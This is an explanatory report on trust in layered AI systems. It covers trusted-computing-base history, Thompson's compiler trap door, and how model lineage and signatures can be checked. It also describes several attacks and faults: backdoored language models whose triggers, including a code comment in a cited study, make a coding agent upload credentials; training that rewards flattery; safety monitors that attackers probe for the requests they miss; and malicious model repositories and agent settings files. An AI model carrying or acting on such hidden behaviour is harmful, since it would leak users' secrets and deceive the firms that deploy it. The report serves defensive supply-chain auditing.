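# Trust in layered AI systems built on foundation models that downstream developers cannot inspect

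## What a trusted base is, and how AI systems come to be built in layers

Most products that use artificial intelligence combine the work of several organisations. One trains a large general-purpose model, called a base model or foundation model, at a cost few others could afford. Others adapt that model to a task, shrink it, run it on their machines, or write the software through which people use it. The organisations that supply the model are called upstream, and those that build on it are called downstream. For example, a hospital that buys a note-taking assistant may deal with a software firm that rents access to a model it did not train and cannot inspect. If that model has a fault, planted or accidental, the assistant can inherit it, and neither the hospital nor the firm is well placed to notice.

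Security engineers faced a version of this problem decades before language models existed. Every program runs on an operating system, a processor and other components that its author did not make, and some of them can undo any protection the author adds. Engineers call the components with this power the trusted computing base.

### The trusted computing base

The idea of a trusted base comes from military computing. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, partly to save money and get information faster. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer, but *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the threat of a "malicious user" who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the operating system.

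The answer that Anderson and his panel of specialists proposed rests on a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor works from a table. Its rows list the users and the programs that act for them, its columns list files and other resources, and each cell holds the kinds of access that the one has to the other, such as reading or updating. An attempt that the table does not allow fails. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

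- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the checks can switch them off.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run unchecked, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

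Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it was too large to analyze completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also doubted that break-in tests could offer much reassurance. Every known team of testers had succeeded so far, and a failed attempt would show only that the state of the system was unknown.

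The US military later turned these ideas into a standard for buying computers, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which was first published in 1983 and which engineers know as the Orange Book. The revised edition (Department of Defense, 1985) defined the trusted computing base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", covering the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy, meaning the rules for who may do what. What belongs to the base therefore depends on the policy. A web server may be outside the base of the operating system it runs on, because the operating system can contain it, but it is inside the base of a shopping site that relies on it to keep customers out of each other's accounts.

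Calling a component "trusted" means that the system depends on it, though most people new to this usage take the word as praise. According to course notes from NYU (2025), to trust a component is to assume that it is correct, and so to be in trouble if it is not. A component is *trustworthy* only if there is good reason to expect it to behave as required. A bank clerk who holds the keys to the vault is trusted from the first day, whether or not anyone has checked the clerk's past. In this sense, removing trust from a system improves it, because fewer things can then do harm.

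That is why security engineers try to shrink the trusted base. Components outside it can be buggy, or even hostile, without breaking the policy, so nobody has to vouch for them. Components inside it need close examination, which costs money and gets harder with every addition. The Department of Defense warned that confidence falls as the base's code grows, and it was especially doubtful about systems whose security was added afterwards. The base of such a system tends to spread over most of it, evaluators can judge the system only by testing, and no test of anything so complex is exhaustive. The standard therefore put these systems in its lower classes. To reach the higher ones, a manufacturer had to remove from the base every module that protection did not require.

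### Thompson's compiler attack

Even a small, carefully examined base depends on the tools used to build it. Anderson asked that the compilers used to build a secure system be free of "trap-doors", or that someone check their output independently. Twelve years later, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how such a trap door could go undetected even if someone read all of the source code.

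The attack depends on the difference between source code, which people write and read, and the binary, which is the machine instructions that the computer runs. A compiler turns source code into a binary. The C compiler is itself written in C, so its maintainers use the existing compiler binary to build each new version. Early Unix systems came with source code for everything, and their owners often changed a file and recompiled all their programs, so an attacker who wanted lasting access needed a way in that would survive recompilation.

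Thompson began with the program that checks passwords at login. He altered the compiler's source so that, whenever its input matched a pattern found in the login program, it produced a login binary that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. The login program's source was unchanged, but Thompson admitted that even a casual reader of the compiler's source would have noticed the addition.

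So Thompson added a second alteration. When the compiler compiles its own source, this alteration inserts both alterations into the output. The inserted code has to contain a full copy of itself so that it can insert that copy again next time. Programmers had long written programs for fun whose only output is their own text. Thompson observed that such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra code, which in this case was the login attack.

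The last step was to remove the evidence from the source. Thompson compiled the altered source once with the ordinary compiler, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and then deleted both alterations from the source. Because the corrupted binary now did the compiling, anyone who compiled the clean compiler source got another corrupted compiler, and anyone who compiled the clean login program got a login that admitted Thompson.

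A harmless example in the same lecture shows how a binary can hold something that its source lacks. In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, a character whose numerical code is 11. To add it to the compiler, a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself, and the source will still compile correctly, because the installed binary already contains the number. Each new binary passes the number on to the next, though it no longer appears in the source. The login attack persists in the same way, so the source is clean even though the compiler built from it contains the attack.

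According to the NYU notes, the programmer Russ Cox obtained Thompson's original code in 2023, ran it on a simulator of the old hardware and found that it works as the lecture describes. Thompson's version never spread widely, but a worm that appeared in 2009, Win32.Induc.A, attacked compilers for the language Delphi and put its own code into the programs they built.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can meet that standard, since it rules out bought processors as well as borrowed software. He added that such faults are harder to find at lower levels of a system. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the malicious instructions are still in the binary, where a skilled reverse engineer can find and remove them. The tools for reading binaries might be corrupt too, but engineers have since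 developed ways to expose a bad compiler by rebuilding it independently and comparing the results. The essay adds that a person who can change a neural network's stored numbers can also install hidden behaviour, and that reverse engineers have far less information to work with there.

### The layers of an AI product

An AI product has more layers and more owners than an early Unix system. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a reference system made from 48 open-source projects, which covers only the software. The account below follows the usual order, from the bottom layer up. In practice the order is looser, because developers use records from finished products to train the next model.

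Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, often with images and computer code. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes platform owners, such as social media companies that gather data from their own users, from aggregators that assemble and label data from elsewhere. Both strongly but indirectly influence what later models do, even if they never deal with those models' users.

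The **base model** is a long calculation. It takes in text cut into short pieces, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called *weights*, and outputs a probability for each piece that could come next. Training begins with random weights. The training program compares the model's prediction with the piece that really came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. It repeats this over the whole collection of text. No programmer chooses the final weights, and nobody writes down what each one is for.

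**Post-training.** A base model is trained only to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions and decline dangerous requests. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they show the model examples of requests with good responses and adjust its weights so that it produces similar ones. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. An inspector can read the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the developer specifies a score, and the model may learn to achieve it in ways nobody foresaw.

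**Adapters and compressed copies.** Downstream firms seldom train a model from scratch. They fine-tune an existing model on their own records, or they train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. The best-known method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Others make compressed copies of models to save memory and money. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little, and *distillation* trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A firm that fine-tunes a commercial model often does so on the supplier's computers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) calls this co-creation, with the supplier providing the model and computers and the customer providing specialised data, such as a legal publisher's archive.

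A **released package** contains a model's weights and the files published with them: settings, a vocabulary for splitting up text, a template for formatting conversations, and sometimes code that runs when a user loads the model. Anyone can download the package of an open-weight model, while the owner of a closed model keeps the weights and offers only access to the model.

A **hosting service** loads the weights on to suitable processors and answers requests. The model's developer, a cloud company or the downstream firm may run it. The service depends on the data centres, cooling and power supplies that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) groups together as infrastructure.

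**Application.** The firm that sells the product writes standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), connects it to documents, filters its inputs and outputs, and builds the screen the customer sees.

**Agent and tools.** Many applications now let the model act. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that works on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. The tools may search email, run code or write files, so a bad output at this layer can become a bad action.

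Control and knowledge are divided among these layers roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What they can see of the layer beneath |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Platforms, data vendors, labelling firms | The sources they collect from, often without knowing who wrote what |
| Base model | A large AI developer | The assembled data, in quantities that no staff could read |
| Post-training | Usually the same developer | Nearly everything; an outside firm starting from open weights has only the released files |
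| Adapters and compressed copies | Downstream firms, volunteers, customers of a fine-tuning service | The weights of an open model; the inputs and outputs of a closed one |
| Released package | Whoever uploads the files | The weights, though often little about their history |
| Hosting service | The developer, a cloud company or the downstream firm | The files on its machines, but seldom how anyone trained them |
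| Application | A software firm or an in-house team | Requests and responses, plus whatever the host chooses to disclose |
| Agent and tools | The application's developer and outside tool suppliers | The model's outputs and the actions it requests |

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that this patchwork is normal in the industry and that each party can generally see and control only what it manages. Open weights let an auditor examine the model, but the software around it can stay opaque. What counts as a single component also depends on who is looking. A service that screens posts for abuse looks like one component to the customer who calls it, while the company that runs it sees a model, several filters and a queue of human reviewers.

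Some faults arise from the way layers interact rather than from any single layer. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, an open-weight model generates a response to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a passing bad mood. Each component does roughly what its maker intended, so an audit that examined them separately could pass them all.

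### Hidden behaviour, and what a file check can show

Two kinds of fault in the model itself matter most here, and they arise in different ways. The first is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. The trigger might be an odd phrase, a date or a style of formatting. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data or by altering the weights directly. The Orange Book's glossary described an earlier form of this attack in 1985, the trap door, which it defined as a hidden mechanism that gets round a system's protection and that someone activates in a way that is not apparent, for instance with a special sequence of keys.

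Researchers measure a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the hidden behaviour. If a tester puts the trigger into 200 requests and the model misbehaves on 190 of them, the rate is 95 per cent. The rate means little unless researchers also test the same model on ordinary requests. A backdoor is dangerous because the model behaves well on those requests, so a tester who does not know the trigger may see nothing wrong.

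*Misalignment* occurs when a model pursues aims, or shows dispositions, that its developers did not intend. It requires neither an attacker nor a trigger. For example, if the people scoring responses during reinforcement learning give slightly higher marks to answers that agree with them, training will favour flattery over accuracy, even though the developers did not intend it. A downstream developer who sees one strange answer usually cannot tell whether it comes from sabotage, a by-product of training or chance.

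Developers have good tools for a narrower task, checking whether a file is the one its publisher released. A *hash* is a short string, typically 64 characters, that a standard calculation derives from a file of any size. Changing a single digit anywhere in the file gives a completely different string, and for hash functions still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer who downloads a model can compute its hash and compare it with the published value. That comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published value. A *digital signature* addresses this weakness. The publisher keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. The publisher uses the private key to turn the file's hash into a signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that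 file.

The Orange Book similarly required manufacturers of systems in its highest class to show that each customer's copy matched the master copy. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the master copy itself is trustworthy. If Thompson's employer had signed its compiler, the corrupted binary would have carried a valid signature, as would a signed model that already contained a backdoor when its developer released it.

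### Why the weights are the hard part

Anderson judged an operating system of 300,000 instructions too large to check. A model with 100 billion weights has over 300,000 weights for each of those instructions, and a person reading one weight per second nonstop would need over 3,000 years to finish. Interpreting the weights is a bigger obstacle than reading them. A machine instruction has a fixed meaning, so a specialist can find the place where Thompson's compiler tests for the login program. But the effect of a single weight depends on the other weights and on the input, and a backdoor may be spread across many of them. Researchers can explain parts of what happens inside some models, but they cannot yet read a large one and list everything it will do.

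A model also behaves differently from the components that the reference monitor was designed for. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that traditional trusted bases are deterministic, so a memory protection either blocks an instruction or does not. A model can give different outputs to the same request. Training it never to do something gives a statistical result, which depends on the inputs and their context. They give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests. That rate is good against random errors, but an attacker can search for the 1 per cent of requests that the monitor fails to refuse.

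The traditional remedy would be to move such a component outside the trusted base and surround it with simpler checks. Designers disagree about how far this can go. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places the language model outside the trusted base, while Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, counts the model's weights and system prompt among the trusted components. Outside checks are enough for some policies. For example, a fixed rule can stop the hospital's note-taking assistant from emailing a patient's record to a stranger, whatever the model outputs, but it cannot detect that a summary has left out an allergy. Unless a clinician checks every note against the consultation, the hospital depends on the model's weights for complete summaries, so the weights have to be in the trusted base even though they are too large to read.

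## Listing what a deployment relies on

Before a firm can examine or shrink its trusted base, it has to list what the base contains. The list fits in a short table. Most of the work is finding components that nobody had thought of as components, and admitting how little evidence there is that some of them can be trusted.

### How to make the list

For each component, the firm records who supplied it, which property the firm relies on, what evidence supports that property, and what happens if the property fails. An engineer can find most of the components by tracing a single request from the user's keyboard to the product's last action and listing everything that handles it. The engineer then asks what each component was built from, and asks the same of each answer until nobody knows. This adds the base model under an adapter to the list, and then the base model's training data.

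Some components handle no requests and are easy to miss. A blog post by Hemingway (2026), *AI Supply Chain Integrity*, lists seven kinds to look for: pre-trained models, fine-tuning data, document collections that the model searches, tool definitions, prompt templates, software libraries and evaluation benchmarks. Benchmarks are on the list because a firm that chose its model by a test score is relying on the test. A compromised library can do damage even when the model is sound. In March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call models from different providers. Hemingway gives an estimate that this put 500,000 credentials at risk.

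The property needs to be specific enough for an engineer to test or enforce, such as "the agent never sends the contents of a password file to an outside address" rather than "the model is safe." One component may need several rows, because a firm can have good evidence that a model writes working code but none that it lacks a backdoor. The evidence column is more useful when it separates what the supplier stated or signed from what the firm checked.

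For the last entry, the engineer assumes the property is false and looks for anything else that would stop the harm. If nothing would, the component belongs to the trusted base, and the firm should focus its effort on any such component whose evidence column is empty.

### A coding agent as an example

A hypothetical software firm runs a coding agent, a model that reads the firm's code, edits files and runs commands. The firm chose an open-weight base model from a large AI developer. The full model costs too much to run, so the firm uses a compressed copy that a volunteer uploaded to a model-sharing site. A consultancy supplied an adapter for the programming framework the firm uses. A hosting company runs the compressed copy with the adapter attached, and the firm's own program sends requests to the host's endpoint, the network address for reaching the model. The firm's first list might look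 like this.

| Component | Supplier | Property relied on | Evidence so far | If the property fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A large AI developer | Has no hidden behaviour | Good benchmark scores, which do not bear on this | A trigger in a code file makes the agent leak secrets or write flawed code |
| Compressed copy | A volunteer | Behaves like the base model, with slightly lower accuracy | The volunteer's description | The firm runs a model that nobody has tested |
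| Adapter | A consultancy | Changes only how the model uses one framework | A contract and a demonstration | The adapter brings in hidden behaviour of its own |
| Settings, template and loading code | The same volunteer | Format conversations correctly and do nothing else | None; the files are readable, but nobody has read them | Hostile instructions enter every conversation, or hostile code runs on the host's machines |
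| Hosted endpoint | A hosting company | Runs the agreed model and keeps requests private | A contract and the model name in each response | A different model answers, or the firm's code leaks |
| Agent program and tools | The firm, using open-source libraries | Run only permitted commands | Code review and tests | Any bad output from the layers below becomes an action |

Evidence is scarcest for the base model, where a failure could do great harm. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built a coding model in which a short comment in a code file could trigger a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server. A firm that reviewed only the code its agent wrote would miss the theft, because it happens in a command the agent runs.

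The list also shows that the consultancy trained its adapter on the full base model, but the host attaches it to the compressed copy. Unless the firm tests the adapter with that copy, it has no evidence about the combination it runs.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The firm in the example at least knows which base model it uses. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts under the name Fynn worked this out within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what an application sends over the network. One request contained the model's internal name, `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`.

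Cursor soon confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have named the base model from the start. Moonshot said in a 20 March statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI's training and hosting platform under a commercial partnership. A customer listing Composer 2's suppliers on launch day would have named Cursor but missed Moonshot and Fireworks AI.

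Customers cannot rely on this method to identify a base model. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly did the same for Composer 2. Fynn also found only an internal name, and a different name would not have revealed the base model.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) supplies much of this list. The base model, Kimi K2.5, has 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active at a time. Cursor chose it for its speed and its results on internal tests, which measured how well a model predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about programming, and how well it tracked a program's state. Cursor then trained it further on a large dataset made up mostly of code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and applied reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own tool. The selection tests are good evidence that the base model can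 code but provide no evidence about hidden behaviour, though none of these accounts alleged any.

eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson's statement that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. That figure measures how much work Cursor added, but not how much of Kimi K2.5's behaviour remains, and even a small amount of inherited behaviour can do harm.

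Cursor has since become more open. Its *Composer* page states that the successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (saved set of weights). The page also describes training on real users' sessions and releasing improved checkpoints several times a day. An entry that reads "Composer" does not identify one fixed model, so a useful list needs versions and dates. The product's name can also change. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that Cursor had become Grok Build.

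### How much the public records contain

The obvious place to look up an open model's base model is Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Uploaders can name the model they started from in an optional field. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the site has no mechanism for checking what they enter.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the records of all 1,922,385 models on the site as of 8 August 2025. Uploaders had named a base model for 29.6 per cent of them and training datasets for 7.1 per cent (136,890 models). The base-model figure is hard to interpret because an empty field could mean either that the model was trained from scratch or that the uploader left out its base. Missing datasets are more clearly a gap in the records,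 since every model has training data somewhere in its history.

Information also gets lost when developers build models into products. Jewitt and colleagues took models whose files included a full licence and a copyright notice, and searched for the notice in applications that used them. They found it in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75 per cent). Developers who drop a notice may still know which model they use, but an outsider who reads their code has one less way to find out.

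Even when a model's record names its parent, it often omits how someone changed the parent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left blank more than half of the fields for licence and reuse method (the kind of change made, such as fine-tuning or quantisation). They trained a program to fill in missing fields from each model's settings file and tags. It predicted the type of model correctly 97.7 per cent of the time and the task 91.3 per cent of the time. This makes the records more complete, but it cannot show whether someone tampered with a model on its way to the developer, because a tampered copy can have the same settings file.

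The same group surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in applications to find out why tracing is hard (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*). Only 27.9 per cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the users traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent. Both publishers and users said that records are scattered over several sites and that many base models are undocumented. Publishers also left documentation incomplete because of time pressure and technical complexity.

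Nearly half of the publishers (48.8 per cent) rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, against a quarter of the users, who are closest to the finished product and inherit the most layers. The survey is small, and only about one in fourteen invited publishers and one in nineteen invited users took part. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer. If so, the true share who trace a model's ancestry is even lower than the reported share.

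### Inferring a missing base

When the record is empty, the model itself may contain evidence of its origin. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model's weights stay close to its parent's, while models trained separately have unrelated weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that uses this difference. It compares weights at fixed positions, which are the same for any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it needs 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes. In one test, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

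The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the test was small and does not prove that errors cannot happen. The tool can recognise only the 37 base models in its reference collection, and someone who deliberately rearranges a model's weights can defeat most of its comparisons.

Rounding a model's weights to four bits or fewer changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does. Although the tool would still find the right parent for the volunteer's copy, it could not tell whether the volunteer had only compressed the model or had also fine-tuned it lightly. The firm would want to know, because Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor by fine-tuning.

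In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed another test that uses only weights. In their benchmarks, every fine-tuned, pruned or quantised descendant scored higher than every independent model. The test shows that two models share ancestry but not which came first. It also classifies distilled models as unrelated, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that no comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the student never receives the teacher's weights. If a student has learned bad behaviour from its teacher, comparing weights will not identify the teacher.

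None of this helps with a closed product like Composer 2, whose customers never see the weights. Some methods need only the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it assigns to its training examples, and models derived from it keep part of that increase. Ogawa and colleagues compared these probabilities across families of seven to nine related models to work out which model was derived from which. They identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when they had the actual training examples, compared with 13 to 17 per cent for a random guess. However, they assumed that the investigator knows every fine-tuning task and can access every model in the family, which is seldom true of a customer.

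An investigator with less access can compare models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models' outputs agree more than those of unrelated models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links. When the investigator already suspected a particular parent model, almost every link the test reported was real. Using more prompts revealed more real links but also produced more false ones, because the test began to link similar models that had no common origin.

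Published text is much weaker evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that compares text with a model's training record. Even with an unmodified model, the test needed several hundred thousand tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to give consistent results. It also requires the original training data, which few outsiders have.

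A method for identifying a model's base model can score well on a benchmark and still be useless on undocumented models, where someone would need it. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) examined a benchmark in which programs predict a model's base from a large graph of Hugging Face records. Searching the model's own description for the base's name did nearly as well as the best method, because uploaders had written the name there.

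### AI bills of materials

Software makers often supply a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both record each component's name, version, supplier, licence and file hashes.

SPDX 3.0 has an AI section that covers a model's type, training, performance, known limitations and assessed safety risk. It can also link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. CycloneDX attaches a model card, a structured description of the model's task, architecture, datasets, measured performance and intended uses. It can also list a component's ancestors. In the example, a good bill of materials would link the volunteer's copy to the exact version of the base model and list the consultancy's adapter as a separate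 component.

Few developers produce such bills so far, and those who want to often lack the information. A volunteer who does not know what data went into the base model cannot list it, and a tool that copies an uploader's entries automatically will also copy any mistakes in them.

Even a complete and honest bill of materials would leave the hardest entries in the firm's list unchanged, because it identifies components and the firm relies on their properties. A bill could name a dataset of ten million documents without showing that an attacker had written 300 of them, or give the correct hash of a backdoored model. When someone finds a fault in a base model, though, a bill lets firms with good records quickly look up which of their products contain that model, which is the starting point for any recall.

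### What the layers add up to

The example firm depends on six layers, and a fault in any of them can harm it. Suppose that each layer has a 0.99 probability of being sound, meaning that it has the properties in the firm's list, and that faults in different layers are independent. The probability that all six are sound is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94.

The risk of at least one fault is therefore about 6 per cent, nearly six times the risk from a single layer. These probabilities and all those below are illustrative rather than estimates, because nobody has measured how often base models or adapters contain hidden faults. The 0.99 is used only to show how risks combine.

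The same calculation shows where to spend effort. If the adapter's probability is 0.90 and the other five layers stay at 0.99, the overall probability falls to about 0.86. Raising the adapter to 0.99 brings it back to 0.94, while making the other five layers perfect would raise it only to 0.90.

For one product, the assumption that faults are independent matters little. The chance of at least one fault cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 6 per cent here. If faults tend to occur together, the chance of no fault can only rise, to at most 99 per cent.

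When many products share a base model, a fault in that model can affect all of them at once. Suppose each of 100 products has a 1 per cent chance that its base is faulty. If each has a separate base and the faults are independent, one product on average will have a faulty base, and the chance that all 100 do is negligible. If they all use the same base, the average is still one, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none is affected and a 1 per cent chance that all are.

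Many products are in the second position. Podstawski notes that a large share of the models on Hugging Face derive from a few popular base models, and Jewitt and colleagues traced one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to 907 applications. Weaknesses can pass from a base model to the models derived from it. Ogawa and colleagues cite earlier research in which hostile prompts that attackers tuned on a base model worked better on its descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models.

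Shared bases also weaken the common safeguard of having a second model review the first one's work. If each model has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault and the faults are independent, both are faulty once in 10,000 cases. If both inherit the fault from one base, both are faulty once in 100. Fine-tuning might remove an inherited fault from some products. But even if each model independently had a 50 per cent chance of losing it, both would be faulty once in 400 cases. Two models with the same individual risk but separate bases would both be faulty once in 40,000.

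A firm that wants an independent reviewer has to compare base models as well as suppliers. In March 2026, a customer could have used Kimi K2.5 to review code from Composer 2 and mistakenly believed that the models were unrelated because they came from companies in different countries.

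## Checking the files: signatures, code, templates and number formats

The software firm in the example runs a compressed model that a volunteer uploaded, along with settings, a template and loading code that nobody at the firm has read. With little effort, the firm can check whether these are the files their publisher released, and it can read the human-readable parts. Neither check covers the weights themselves. The format that stores the weights and the machine that runs them also affect what the model does.

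### How a publisher signs a model

A model package usually contains several files. If a publisher signed each one separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the template from an older one, and every file would still pass. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, avoids this by covering the whole package with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describe the main steps:

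1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the package, including the weights, settings and vocabulary.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the program also records the signature in a public log.
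5. The user's program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. It also checks that the signer is the person or organisation the user expected.

The log addresses a weakness of ordinary signing keys, which a thief can steal and use to sign malicious files in the owner's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which an employee or a build system logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that links the signature to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Each signature goes into the log, where a company can look for releases it did not approve. OMS also accepts companies' own long-lived keys, which do not require the log.

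Users need to check the signer's identity, because anyone, including an attacker, can produce a valid signature. CoSAI advises organisations to decide in advance which signers they accept. It also recommends verifying a model both after downloading it and just before loading it into memory, since someone could change the files in between.

### Which hubs have adopted it

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, and that this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. If someone tampered with the model between training and signing, the signature would cover the tampered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing at the end of training as well.

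Signing seems less widely adopted elsewhere. When Sigstore announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, it named Hugging Face and Kaggle only as hubs that could integrate it. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, report that people redistribute GGUF models without signatures or records of who built them. The GGUF format packs a compressed model into a single file and accounts for about 89.5 per cent of the compressed models on Hugging Face.

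The volunteer's copy therefore probably has no signature. A signature on the original model would not help, because compression changes the weights and therefore their hashes. CoSAI describes a more advanced scheme in which the volunteer would sign the copy, link that signature to the original developer's, and so add a signed entry to the model's lineage record. The firm would then know who was responsible for a bad copy, but it would still have to trust the volunteer's claim that compression was the only change.

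### Valid signatures on harmful files

A valid signature from the right signer shows who released the files and that nobody, including a dishonest or hacked hub, has altered them since. As with Thompson's compiler, the files may still have been harmful when the publisher signed them. Publishers can also sign claims about a model, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, so users can stop trusting a publisher who lied, but the claim may still be false.

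The Miasma worm showed how much harm software with valid records can do. On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of at least 32 packages under Red Hat's name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. These versions stole login credentials, including those for cloud services. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that the packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week.

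According to the security company Snyk, the evidence indicates that the attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add a build script to two Red Hat repositories, bypassing code review. The script ran as part of the repositories' normal automation, requested an identity token in the usual way and published the packages. The packages therefore carried valid provenance records, which are signed statements of the repository and build process that a package came from. Microsoft (2026), whose researchers investigated the attack, also described the signatures as authentic. The records were accurate too, because Red Hat's repositories had built the packages, so a careful user could have verified the signatures and the records and still installed the malware.

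Signing a model through Sigstore relies on the same kind of identity token, so an attacker with a hijacked account could sign a malicious model in the same way. The public log would record the signature, so a company that compared the log with its planned releases could catch the attack, but only after the model was released.

The worm soon spread beyond packages. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that between 3 and 5 June the attackers added files to source code repositories on GitHub. Some were settings files for coding tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which ran a malicious script as soon as a developer started a session in the project. On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in under two minutes. A firm with a coding agent therefore has to treat settings files as code in any project the agent opens.

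Other attackers pretend to be a trusted publisher. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded and ran data-stealing malware on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository included instructions for users to start the script themselves, and that Hugging Face had since disabled access.

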